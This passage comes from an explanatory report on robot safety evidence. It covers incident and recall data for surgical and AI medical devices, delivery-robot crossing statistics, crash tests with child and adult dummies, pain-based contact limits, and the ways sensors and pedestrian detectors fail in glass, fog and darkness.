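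It is also unclear how many malfunctions the database misses. Alemzadeh and colleagues found malfunctions in 0.46% of procedures, about a sixth of the 3% average in hospitals' published studies of their own robots. But *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled published results and found device malfunctions in 0.1% of procedures and instrument malfunctions in 0.4%, which together come close to the database's figure. The apparent under-reporting therefore depends heavily on which hospital studies are used for comparison.

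Paciotti and colleagues put injuries caused by malfunctions at 0.01% of procedures, or about 10 per 100,000. The newer database study's figure of 55 per 100,000 includes injuries with any suspected link to the robot, so both figures could be right.

### Positioning errors under many labels

The da Vinci figures provide little evidence about errors in registration and navigation, because most da Vinci operations don't depend on aligning a scan with the patient. Reports about robots for hip and knee replacement are more informative. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) covers all 140 reports about these systems that Australia's regulator received between July 2012 and December 2025. Industry submitted 137 of them.

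Eight of the 15 reports on an older Zimmer navigation system described a display that did not match the surgical result. In one case, the display indicated that the surgeon had restored the hip's correct sideways position, but later images showed otherwise. None of the eight mentioned an error message during the operation. These reports come closest to describing the silent positioning errors that make surgical navigation dangerous, though the published descriptions don't show whether tracking, registration or something else went wrong.

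Of 46 reports about ROSA Recon, a knee surgery robot, 27 described a difference between the planned and actual bone cuts. One cut planned at 9.5 mm measured 13 mm even though the system had validated it. Faulty tracking could produce this result, but so could a saw blade that bends in hard bone.

Reporters had spread those 27 cases across eight categories. Anyone who searched only for the code "Output Problem" would have found nine reports and missed some of the 27. Reports about another system, NAVIO/Cori, were also filed under different codes. Its software should warn the surgeon when a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone, which can make a later fracture more likely. Eleven reports from early 2025 described this warning as missing, under four different codes, including "Mechanical Failure". Seven arrived on one day, which suggests that a company filed them as a batch.

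Counting these codes can therefore miss a fault that is obvious in the descriptions. But reading the descriptions doesn't provide a rate, because that also requires the number of procedures. Rowe and Rowe found usable national procedure totals for only two financial years, and those totals did not separate the different robots. The number of reports rose from 16 in 2024 to 48 in 2025. It may rise again because Australian healthcare facilities have had to report adverse events since March 2026, so a higher total for 2026 would not by itself show that the robots had become less accurate.

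### Reports and recalls for AI devices

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 medical devices that use AI. At least 115 of the reports, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

Neither number is a count of AI errors. The larger one can include a broken cable or a flat battery in a device that happens to use AI, and the smaller one can include ordinary software faults, such as crashes. The smaller one can also miss perception errors, because a nurse may write that a screen showed the wrong position without mentioning software. The FDA also says its list of AI devices is incomplete.

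Counts can also change after an investigation. At least 16 reports claimed that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Such a failure is a missed detection, although the monitors are not robots. Medtronic reviewed all 16 cases and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It blamed some of the others on how the data appeared on screen but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Outside readers can't tell whether the true number of missed events is closer to one or 16.

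Recalls are firmer evidence of a defect because a company or regulator has decided that something needs correcting, but they are weaker evidence of harm because a company can recall a device before it injures anyone. A recall can also leave the device in use and consist of a warning and a software update, as it did with ROSA Brain.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared up to November 2024, MedTech Dive reported. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of clearance.

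The 182 recalls may not represent 182 different faults. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* counts each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall, and counts the underlying problems separately. One faulty program used in three products could therefore add three to the total.

The number of recalls that involved perception errors is not established. According to MedTech Dive, the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. The first category can include perception errors, such as software overlooking a tumour on a scan. But a poorly calibrated sensor or a mistake in a formula can also produce a wrong measurement, so not every recall in that category can be counted as a perception failure.

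*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled, compared with 60 of 950 (6.3%) in the study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues. The cut-off date and the definition of an AI device can change the result. Most of the recalls among the 903 devices involved radiology, so they are better evidence about software that helps doctors read images than about robots that move instruments.

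Recalls may still help identify which products need more testing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This association doesn't prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls, because makers that run such studies may also design and check their products more carefully.

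### Pavement robots without a common register

Public authorities have much less information about pavement robots. Estonia's accident register listed no casualty accident involving a delivery robot when ERR News reported on the Tallinn collision, but the register may be incomplete.

The United States has no uniform policies for delivery robots and their use of pavements, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. It lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps that recent research has identified. Without a shared definition of an incident, one operator might report every contact with a pedestrian, while another reports only injuries that lead to a claim. The first operator's robots would then appear more dangerous because it reports more.

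Some city rules may also leave less evidence to examine. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that San José did not allow robots to record anything during a 2021 pilot. Hoboken, New Jersey, does not let its pavement-survey robots store personal information. These rules protect the privacy of passers-by, but a complete ban on recording would leave an investigator without camera footage after a collision. A city could protect privacy and still keep some evidence by letting robots save only the seconds around an impact.

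### What 4,000 crossings can prove

Rhein-Zeitung (2026) reported that, after the Tallinn collision, Starship said its robots had successfully passed the same junction more than 4,000 times. A short calculation shows how much that record can prove about their safety.

Let p be the chance that a robot fails on one passage. If the passages are independent and equally risky, the chance of 4,000 passages without a failure is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this chance to 5%:

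(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/4,000 = 0.075%

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about one in 1,333. Starship's fleet makes 100,000 road crossings a day, according to Estonia.ee. If it failed at that upper limit, it would fail about 75 times a day.

Both 0.075% and 75 are upper limits, not accident rates, and the real numbers could be far lower. A failure also becomes an accident only if somebody is in the way. Starship's reported statement does not define success, so crossing an empty road on a red light might even count as a success.

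The assumption that all passages are alike is also doubtful. Starship blamed the collision partly on darkness and a lit billboard, which would not have affected a passage at noon. If one passage in ten took place in the dark, only about 400 would be relevant to that hazard, and the limit for crossings in the dark would be 3/400, or 0.75%, ten times as high. The robots also share software, so a mistake by one may be likely in all of them under the same conditions. One Tallinn junction also cannot represent every crossing in seven countries.

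The calculation so far leaves out the collision. Including it gives one failure in about 4,001 passages, or 25 in 100,000, and raises the 95% upper limit to about 119 in 100,000. This estimate is also biased, because people looked up this junction's record only after something had gone wrong there.

Starship probably has the data for a much better estimate. To show that a fleet making 100,000 crossings a day fails less than once a day, an operator would need about 300,000 comparable crossings without a failure, which is three days of operation. Estonia.ee reports that Starship trains its software on a dataset of about 200 million crossings. A city would learn much more than it can from the 4,000 successes if Starship published the number of red-light crossings, near misses and contacts in that dataset, with a definition of each.

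### Watching robots on the street

Observers on the pavement can record events that no register contains. In autumn 2021, graduate students at San José State University followed Kiwibot delivery robots for 12 hours. They spent nine hours in the city centre, where the pavements were wide and the robots followed fixed routes, and three in a crowded shopping centre. They kept their distance from the robots to avoid influencing people's behaviour. Alexander reports no collisions with people or objects.

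Close calls with a person made up 43% of the recorded close calls and incidents, and close calls with animals another 14%. These are shares of the recorded events, so they don't show how often encounters were dangerous. Some of the most worrying cases involved fast-moving drivers and cyclists who did not see the small robot. Their failure to see it was part of the danger, whatever the robot's sensors had detected.

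The lack of collisions in 12 hours is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the period is so short. By the same reasoning as for the Tallinn junction, it is compatible with a collision rate of up to 3/12 per hour, or one every four hours of robot travel. The true rate is very probably much lower, but showing that would take far more observation.

The robots stopped often and started again seemingly at random. Pedestrians usually walked around them, and the robots moved around people much less often, so the pedestrians helped bring about the result of no collisions. When a robot stops unexpectedly, an attentive adult may prevent a crash by stepping aside, but a small child or someone who cannot see the robot may not.

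In nine hours of observation, robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and bystanders helped every time. Once, construction workers went out of their way to free a robot from wires on an active building site. They did so safely, but a passer-by freeing a robot from a tram track could be hurt without the robot touching them.

An observer can see that a robot has stopped but not why. The cause may be a false detection, a real obstacle that the software could not plan a route around, or a lost data link. A count of stops, like a count of injuries, therefore does not measure how many perception errors occurred.

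#### Blocked paths and disabled pedestrians

The students also questioned 82 people on the street and interviewed 39 residents and representatives of community organisations. More than 80% of those questioned on the street felt safe or very safe around the robots, but many had never seen one in person, so their answers partly reflect first impressions. Kiwibot also provided logistical support for the project. The interviewees' main safety concern was that robots might block pavements or crossings that people with physical disabilities need, though none of them had seen or heard of a robot doing this.

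A robot can block someone's path without a near miss. If it stops a metre from a wheelchair user, on the only ramp down to the crossing, there is no danger of a collision and its software may have worked perfectly, but the wheelchair user may have to wait, turn back or find another way into the road. For someone who walks with a white cane, a robot that keeps stopping and starting may be harder to avoid than a fixed obstacle, because it may have moved by the time they reach it.

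The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center photographed a robot in Jersey City that had reached a ramp blocked by an illegally parked vehicle. The robot stopped to determine whether it could continue. Stopping is a sensible response to an obstacle, but a waiting robot further obstructs the ramp for anyone who needs it. An injury register would not record this, but a city could count such events by logging where robots stop and for how long.

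The centre also cites a September 2025 CBS News report about a man with cerebral palsy in West Hollywood, California, who raised concerns after a collision with a delivery robot. One case can't show whether disabled pedestrians face a higher risk than others. Researchers would need to know how often disabled pedestrians encounter robots. They would also need to record near misses, blocked paths and injuries separately, because a combined count could hide one serious injury among many short delays.

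## Crash tests with slow robots

When neither the robot nor the pedestrian gives way in time, the injury depends partly on the robot's kinetic energy, which is the energy it has because it is moving:

E = ½mv²

Here m is the mass in kilograms and v is the speed in metres per second. A 60 kg robot has about 83 joules of kinetic energy at 6 km/h and about 280 joules at 11 km/h. The speed less than doubles, but the energy more than triples because it depends on the square of the speed. Starship's robot weighs 36 kg empty and has about 57 joules at 6.4 km/h.

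### Where the energy goes

If the person is free to move, the robot pushes them along, and only part of its energy goes into compressing the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, treat the robot and the struck body part as two masses with a spring between them. The energy that goes into the spring is

½μv², with μ = (m₁ × m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the robot's mass and m₂ the mass of the struck body part. If a 60 kg robot hits a free-standing 15 kg child at 3.1 m/s (about 11 km/h), it has 288 joules, but only 58 of them go into the compression. A 133 kg robot at the same speed has 639 joules, and 65 go into the compression. More than doubling the robot's mass therefore adds only about 12% to the energy that squeezes the child.

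A child with a wall behind them cannot be pushed backward, so nearly all of the lighter robot's 288 joules go into the compression, five times as much as when the child is free to move.

The robot's shape and stiffness also affect the risk of injury, because a flat, soft panel spreads the force over a larger area and a longer time than a hard corner does. The shin and the chest also tolerate different loads. KAN (2014), a German commission on workplace safety standards, reported that a study had found no physical quantity that gives useful general limits for every kind of load and every part of the body.

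### The Swiss crash tests

The most detailed crash tests of a robot this size took place at a car-testing centre in Biel, Switzerland. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) reports these tests, which used Qolo, a wheeled device that carries people who cannot walk. Qolo weighed 60 kg in the tests without a passenger, which represented a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg in the tests with a dummy on board.

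A rail system drove Qolo into a standing child dummy 14 times and a standing adult dummy five times, at 1.0, 1.5 or about 3.1 m/s. The child dummy was 1.05 metres tall, weighed 15 kg and represented a child aged three to five. The adult dummy represented an average American man. The researchers set the height of a flat nylon plate on the robot's front so that it hit the child dummy's head, chest or legs, or the adult dummy's lower leg.

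Sensors recorded head acceleration, the forces in the neck and the adult's leg, and how far the chest caved in. The researchers used injury curves from car safety research to convert these readings into probabilities of injury. In the table, "serious" means level 3 or above on the scale used in car crash tests, and "moderate" means level 2 or above, such as a broken shin.

| Part struck | Robot's mass | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
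|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's chest, serious injury | 60 kg | 0.4% | 1.1% | 32.4% |
| Child's chest, serious injury | 133 kg | 0.5% | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| Child's head, serious injury | 133 kg | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Adult's lower leg, moderate injury | 133 kg | 7.7% | 14.9% | 22–33% |

With the 60 kg robot, the estimated risk to the child's chest rose about thirtyfold between 1.5 and 3.1 m/s, although the kinetic energy rose only about fourfold. A robot that brakes too late to avoid a collision can therefore still prevent much of the harm.

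The study's abstract gives a chest risk of 50% and a head risk of 14%, both for the 133 kg device with a passenger. The chest risk for the 60 kg robot is 32.4%. The researchers did not test this robot against the child's head or the adult's leg, so it has no head figure.

The chest percentages are also less certain than they look. Another test of the 133 kg device gave an estimate of 40.3% instead of 50.8%, even though the speed was slightly higher, at 3.2 m/s. The choice of injury curve may matter even more. The study's supplement cites thresholds from seat-belt tests, in which 33 mm of chest compression gives a child a 20% risk of serious injury. The deepest compression in Biel was 27.6 mm, so the risk would be below 20% on that scale. Paez-Granados and Billard instead used a more cautious conversion from airbag research. A nylon plate loads the chest somewhat differently from either a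 belt or an airbag, and there are few data on real injuries in children to show which is closer.

The chest estimates mainly cover broken ribs. A blow can damage a child's internal organs without breaking a rib, and the researchers did not have enough data to estimate that risk. They also had no adult female dummy. They calculated from the compression force in the shin that a woman under 40 is about 1.7 times as likely as a man of the same age to suffer a fracture, and that the risk is higher in old age.

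#### The fall afterwards

The child dummy fell in all 14 of its collisions and the adult dummy in three of its five. In the other two, the adult dummy stayed up because its release mechanism failed. In seven of the child dummy's falls, the estimated risk of a serious head injury was above 50%. The tests show how bad a landing on concrete can be, but not how often a real pedestrian would fall, because people can take a step to recover their balance.

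Slower collisions did not consistently lead to gentler landings. After the 60 kg robot hit the child dummy's chest, the estimated risk from the fall was 62% at 1.0 m/s, 12% at 1.5 m/s and 99% at 3.1 m/s. The adult dummy's risk was 78% after a collision at 1.5 m/s but close to zero after one at 3.1 m/s. How the dummy landed seems to have mattered more than the robot's speed. A slower robot is presumably less likely to knock someone over, but a person who does fall may be hurt just as badly.

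Children are at a disadvantage because they are light. In the two-mass calculation, a 60 kg robot moving at 3.1 m/s accelerates a free-standing 15 kg child to about 2.5 m/s by the moment of greatest compression, and an 81.5 kg adult to about 1.3 m/s.

#### Softer surfaces and safe speeds

The researchers also fitted a computer model to the head impacts and used it to test other masses, speeds and materials. Above 20 kg, the robot's mass made little difference, because a child's head is so much lighter than the robot. Replacing nylon with a soft rubber cut the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82%. Elsewhere the paper describes the improvement from such a change as "up to two times", so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

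The main text gives 1.41 m/s (5 km/h) as the relative speed at which the model puts a child's risk of skull fracture at 5%, but the supplement gives it as the robot's own speed, with the pedestrian moving towards it and a relative speed of 3.0 m/s. The supplement fits the crash data better, because a blow to the head at 1.5 m/s carried an estimated risk of serious injury of only 0.1%. A regulator who relied on the main text would set a stricter speed limit than the model supports.

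In the same model, a young child can suffer concussion at a relative speed of 1.65 m/s. A collision would reach that speed if a child ran head first at 1.5 m/s into a robot that was barely moving, so stopping just before contact does not remove every danger.

### How current delivery robots differ

Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young write in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that most pavement robots weigh no more than 45 kg and travel at up to 7 km/h. They expect larger and faster ones to follow. A 45 kg robot moving at 7 km/h has about 85 joules of kinetic energy, less than a third of what the test robot had in the fastest collisions.

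The lower mass offers less protection than this suggests. Against a free-standing 15 kg child, a 45 kg robot puts only about 6% less energy into the compression than a 60 kg robot at the same speed. The lower speed helps much more, but only if the pedestrian is standing still. A robot at 6.4 km/h and an adult walking towards it at 1.5 m/s collide at a relative speed of about 3.3 m/s, slightly faster than in the most severe tests.

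A robot's height affects which part of the body it hits. Paez-Granados and Billard list Starship's robot as 0.56 metres tall, well below the 0.84 metres at which they struck a child dummy's head. Its body would probably hit a standing three-year-old in the legs, hips or abdomen. The researchers also considered testing the pelvis, but the dummy had too few sensors there to estimate an injury. Starship's robot could still hit the head of a child who is sitting or has fallen over. A delivery robot made by the Chinese retailer JD could hit a standing child in the head. They list it as 1.09 metres tall, with an unloaded weight of about 120 kg and a speed of 4.17 m/s (15 km/h).

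The tests used a stiff, broad, flat nylon plate, while a delivery robot may have a flexible shell, rounded edges, exposed wheels or a hard lid. A flexible shell would soften the blow and a hard edge could concentrate it, so the Swiss percentages can't be applied directly to delivery robots.

### Limits for robots that work beside people

Factories already have limits for contact between people and collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, sets a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. Zanella and colleagues report that a 2025 revision of the main standard for industrial robot installations adopted these limits unchanged.

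The limits are based on pain. ISO/TS 15066 allows no injuries, even slight ones, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. *Pain threshold map*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), describes how researchers at the University of Mainz measured when pain begins. They held each volunteer still and pressed a rounded plunger, 14 mm square, against 29 points on the body. They increased the force slowly, by 2 to 5 newtons a second, until the volunteer pressed a button to report pain.

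According to DGUV, the volunteers were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* explains that limits of this kind normally use the third quartile of the results. About three in four volunteers therefore felt pain at or below the limit. In that study's own trial, people began to feel pain below the ISO values. They reached the most pain they could bear only above those values, and testing to that point left very few of them with minor bruising.

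A collision is much faster than the plunger. For contact lasting less than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the slow-contact limit, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* similarly reports that the pain threshold for an impact is typically about double that for pinching.

Researchers disagree about how well the existing limits are supported. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the limits come from a literature survey and that nobody has verified them on human subjects. That is too sweeping, given the Mainz measurements. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), the German research institute where Behrens works, more carefully called most of the limits provisional.

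#### From a force to a speed

An engineer can turn a force limit into a speed limit with the two-mass model. If F is the largest permitted force and k the stiffness of the tissue, the highest permitted speed at impact is

v = F/√(kμ)

Suppose the limit for a brief blow to the lower leg is 200 newtons and the tissue has a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre. The ISO model uses the whole body weight, 75 kg, when a robot hits a standing person's leg, because the leg can't recoil freely. A rigid 40 kg robot could then move at only about 0.18 m/s, or 0.6 km/h. Padding that made the contact a quarter as stiff would double the permitted speed.

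These figures are illustrative, but they show why a delivery robot at walking pace would struggle to meet limits based on pain. The crash tests assess moderate or serious injury instead, so a robot could be very unlikely to break a bone and still exceed the factory limit.

#### Children, older people and falls

The Mainz volunteers included no children and nobody over 66. Behrens and Zimmermann's replacement data also come from people of working age. Older people's bones may break under a force that would only hurt a younger adult, and nobody can work out a child's limits by measuring only adults. Children are also shorter, so a bumper designed around the limit for an adult's shin may hit a small child in the abdomen.

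The limits don't cover falls either. The volunteers sat or stood in a rig that held them in place, and the numbers apply only where the robot touches the body. A gentle push within the limits can still knock over someone who is unsteady. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) treats human tolerance limits as reference values for the conditions in which researchers measured them, which is a sensible approach for robots on pavements.

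### Tests since 2022

No crash test of a current delivery robot seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is on a park-cleaning robot made by Angsa. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Stuttgart in November 2024 in which safety experts drove the robot into four force gauges at 0.3 m/s (about 1 km/h). The gauges varied in stiffness to imitate different parts of the body.

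The robot's camera could detect people but was not certified for safety. The certified protection was a bumper, which reacts only after the robot touches something, so the central question was how hard that first contact would be. The panel found that the robot moved faster when a person steered it remotely, and that its impact force then exceeded the acceptable level. A robot can pass a contact test in automatic mode and fail it under remote control, so tests should cover both modes.

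Memmesheimer and colleagues also point out that industrial standards assume healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace. Parks and pavements are also used by children and older people who don't know what the robot will do and may be unable to get out of its way.

A test with a delivery robot would be simpler to arrange than a car crash test. The robot would need its normal bodywork, a full load and its own brakes, and the dummies would need to include a small child and an older woman. Testers could also place a dummy against a wall, a setup that none of the Swiss collisions included.

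### Injuries without a heavy blow

The cyclist in Jersey City reported a broken collarbone after going over his handlebars. A 75 kg rider at 20 km/h has about 1,160 joules of kinetic energy, about 14 times as much as a 60 kg robot at 6 km/h. Nearly all the energy in such a fall comes from the rider, and a robot that has stopped contributes none. A crash test that measures how hard a robot hits a pedestrian would not cover this danger.

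The passengers who fell inside the bus in Tallinn never touched the robot, so a rubber bumper would not have protected them. Testers could study these accidents by running a bicycle with a dummy rider into a robot, or by braking a bus with dummies standing inside.

Designing robots only to reduce harm to the pedestrians they hit could make the other accidents more likely. A smaller, lower robot might injure a child less, but drivers and cyclists in San José had already failed to notice small robots.

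## Tests of what delivery robots can see

Crash tests measure what happens once a robot hits someone, but a robot that detects a person in time can avoid the collision. The most informative published tests of detection used car sensors, a small drone, a fixed camera and simulated robot arms. None tested a delivery robot now in service, so they are better evidence of which scenes are difficult than of how often a particular robot fails.

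### Why some scenes defeat some sensors

A clean pane of glass is hard to see in a camera image because it has few visible edges and little colour or texture. *Glass Surface Detection* (2025) notes that glass has no clear boundary and that its reflections mix with the scene behind it. Lidar can miss glass because the light that doesn't pass through the pane reflects as if from a mirror, and returns to the sensor only if the beam hits the pane almost squarely. If the pane is turned by 5°, the reflected beam leaves at 10° to its original path and misses a sensor 2 metres away by about 35 cm. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes lidar as dependable for glass only at close range and nearly head-on.

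Fog weakens a lidar's light on the way out and again on the way back. In the model that *FogDrive* (2026) uses, the fraction of light that survives is

e^(−2αR)

where R is the distance to the object and α is the density of the fog, in units of "per metre". Visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value, which makes α about 3 divided by the visibility. With 50 metres of visibility, an object 20 metres away returns about 9% of the light it would return in clear air. At 40 metres it returns less than 1%.

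The droplets also reflect light. If their reflection is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar registers a point in the fog, closer than the object. The same fog can therefore cause both a missed detection and a false one. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that large raindrops can cause false reflections too. Rain reportedly triggered the Pendleton drones' false landings, but this is disputed.

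Darkness affects cameras much more than lidar, which supplies its own light. In dim light a camera needs a longer exposure, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 9 cm in a fifteenth of a second, which smears their outline. *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning* (2026) describes this smearing in night recordings from pavements. Glare from a low sun or a lit sign overloads part of the image sensor and wipes out the detail there. Lidar can't replace the camera at a traffic light because it measures distance, not colour.

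Kerbs are hard to detect because they are low. A 12 cm kerb 10 metres away takes up about 0.7° of the view. Lidar beams are usually 0.1° to 0.4° apart, according to *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, so between about two and seven rows of points land on the kerb. A drop of the same height is harder to detect from above. If a sensor is 50 cm off the ground and 3 metres from the edge, the pavement hides the first 72 cm of the road below. The robot receives no points from that strip, so its software has to infer the drop from the gap. A shiny puddle can leave a similar gap, so a robot that stops at every gap will often stop unnecessarily.

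Lidar beams spaced 0.2° apart are 3.5 cm apart at 10 metres, so a horizontal cable 1 cm thick may lie between two rows of beams along its whole length. The same cable at that distance is about one pixel thick in the image from a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over 90°.

People who are sitting, crouching or lying down lack the upright outline common in training images. They are also close to the ground, so software that ignores low points to avoid braking for bumps may also ignore part of a person.

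### Finding glass with light and sound

In *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania used the mirror-like reflection to find the glass. They fitted a 280-gram drone with a depth camera, which sends out infrared light and measures a distance for each pixel, and an ultrasonic sensor, which measures a single distance of up to 5 metres from the echo of a sound pulse. Combining readings from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion.

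The drone's depth camera sends out light in a wide cone, so one ray often hits a glass pane head-on and reflects straight back. The reflection appears as a small bright spot surrounded by pixels with no reading. The spot's depth gives the distance to the glass, and its position in the image indicates the pane's angle. The software looks for a round spot in an empty region, checks that it persists, and fills the region with the spot's depth, so the drone's map shows a solid surface where it previously had a hole.

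Ultrasound helps with objects behind the glass. The sound bounces off the pane, so the software can discard depth readings from much further away.

In the table, precision is the share of the system's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of the glass cases it found.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, nothing behind the glass | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| At 5°, nothing behind | 85.7% | 83.3% |
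| Head-on, objects behind | 92.1% | 79.6% |
| Head-on, objects behind, no ultrasound | 80.2% | 65.7% |
| At 5°, objects behind | 100% | 41.3% |
| Room with glass on one half | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Hallway with large panes | 82.6% | 62.0% |
| Glass-walled area inside a building | 91.2% | 50.4% |

When there were objects behind the pane, an angle of only 5° roughly halved recall, to 41.3% with or without ultrasound. Hopkins and colleagues explain that ultrasound didn't help because the bright spot was not in front of a background object, and they warn that a fixed ultrasonic sensor becomes less reliable as the angle grows. GDNet, a program that detects glass in ordinary camera images, found 97.2% of the glass at 5° with nothing behind it, but its precision was only 68.2% and it needed more computing power than the drone could spare.

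Stickers on some panes and objects within about 10 cm of the glass prevented the bright spot from forming. Markings that help a camera find a pane can therefore hinder this method. The drone processed two images a second. At that rate, a pavement robot moving at 8 km/h would travel 1.1 metres between updates, almost half the 2.35 metres it needs to stop in the earlier example. The software could process ten images a second, but only by using a whole processor core.

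These tests took place indoors, so they don't show how well the system would detect a bus shelter outside, where infrared light from the sun could drown out a weak reflection. Ultrasound is still promising for preventing a crash like the one in West Town, because it doesn't share the weakness of light-based sensors. In a news article on the GRASP Lab website, Hopkins said that a sound echo can establish that "there is definitely something in front of you" even when it gives little detail about the shape. He is also working on a visual sensor for judging the distance and angle of mirror-like surfaces.

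### Fog, rain and darkness

Researchers test sensors in natural bad weather, in artificial fog, or by altering clear recordings on a computer. Natural weather is the most realistic but the hardest to control. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) ran a test site around the clock from January 2022 to March 2024. Radars, lidars and cameras recorded fixed targets up to 250 metres away while weather instruments measured conditions across the site. Visibility was below 1,000 metres for 206 hours, spread over 102 days.

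Smith and colleagues found that sensor performance fell with heavier rain or lower visibility in several of the cases they analysed. But wet sensor windows and wet targets also affected the readings, and they concluded that it was problematic to specify how severe the weather must be before a sensor becomes untrustworthy. An operator that withdraws its robots above a certain rainfall would have the same difficulty, since a lens can stay wet after the rain stops.

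Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, estimated how far a lidar on a real vehicle could detect objects in heavy fog. In two recordings with a fog density of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, or roughly 14 metres of visibility, the estimated detection range was 17 to 19 metres. In separate test scenarios, a related calculation predicted the distance of first detection with an average error of 1.99 metres. The range depends heavily on the sensor; *MVDFusion* cites only 15 metres for another lidar in fog less than half as dense.

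A range of 17 metres is ample for detecting a pedestrian on the pavement, where the robot in the earlier example needs about 4.6 metres, but it is far too short for crossing a road. A car at 50 km/h covers 17 to 19 metres in about 1.3 seconds, and the robot in the earlier crossing example needs 4 seconds. Many drivers would slow down in fog that thick, but the robot can't rely on that.

Artificial fog is easier to repeat than natural fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 7,527 lidar frames from artificial fog and another 12,000 from a simulator. It reports that the usual signal processing, which keeps only clear peaks, discards most echoes from objects in dense fog. The sensor may therefore receive some information about a hidden object that the software then discards. The dataset doesn't yet include results showing how many more objects a detector could find by using the full signal.

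Computer-generated fog gives researchers the most control. *FogDrive* adds it to simulated driving scenes at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, and *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) adds it to recordings from real roads at 75, 50 and 30 metres. According to the second paper, objects in real fog are hard to label reliably and most real datasets don't record the visibility. Computer-generated fog solves both problems because researchers start with a clear scene and choose how thick to make the fog. But a formula for light in fog doesn't reproduce a wet sensor window or a wet target, both of which complicated the results at the UK site.

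In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 real street images taken from vehicles. On average, the detectors missed 18.8% of adults by day and 37.7% at night. The increase was much smaller for the best detectors. Faster R-CNN's miss rate rose from 4.5% to 7.3%, while ALFNet's rose from 26.5% to 65.1%. The day and night images show different streets and people, so darkness may not account for the whole difference.

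None of these percentages applies directly to a pavement robot. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) argues that vehicle datasets don't carry over to the pavement because the camera height, movement and kinds of object are different. Suitable recordings are becoming available. In the pavement dataset in *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning*, 51% of the sequences were recorded at night, although the dataset contains relatively few cyclists and animals.

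### Whom the detectors miss

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a study by Brandao in which older detectors missed children more often than adults and women slightly more often than men. It also cites tests in which newer detectors were correct more often for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people.

Li and colleagues later tested all three differences with more detectors and more images. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and with little or nothing in front of them. These are the average shares that the eight detectors missed:

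| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The detectors missed children much more often than adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. In relative terms, it was largest for some of the most accurate detectors. Overall, Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, five times the rate, while the much less accurate PRNet missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. A company that chooses a detector for its low average error could therefore still get one that often misses children. The night figures for children are less certain because the main night dataset contains only 68 children.

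Size probably explains part of the gap, since a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. This should matter less for a slow robot than for a car. A one-metre child 5 metres away looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 8.75 metres, and a pavement robot can often stop within 5 metres. A test with a robot's own low-mounted camera is needed to show whether the gap disappears at close range.

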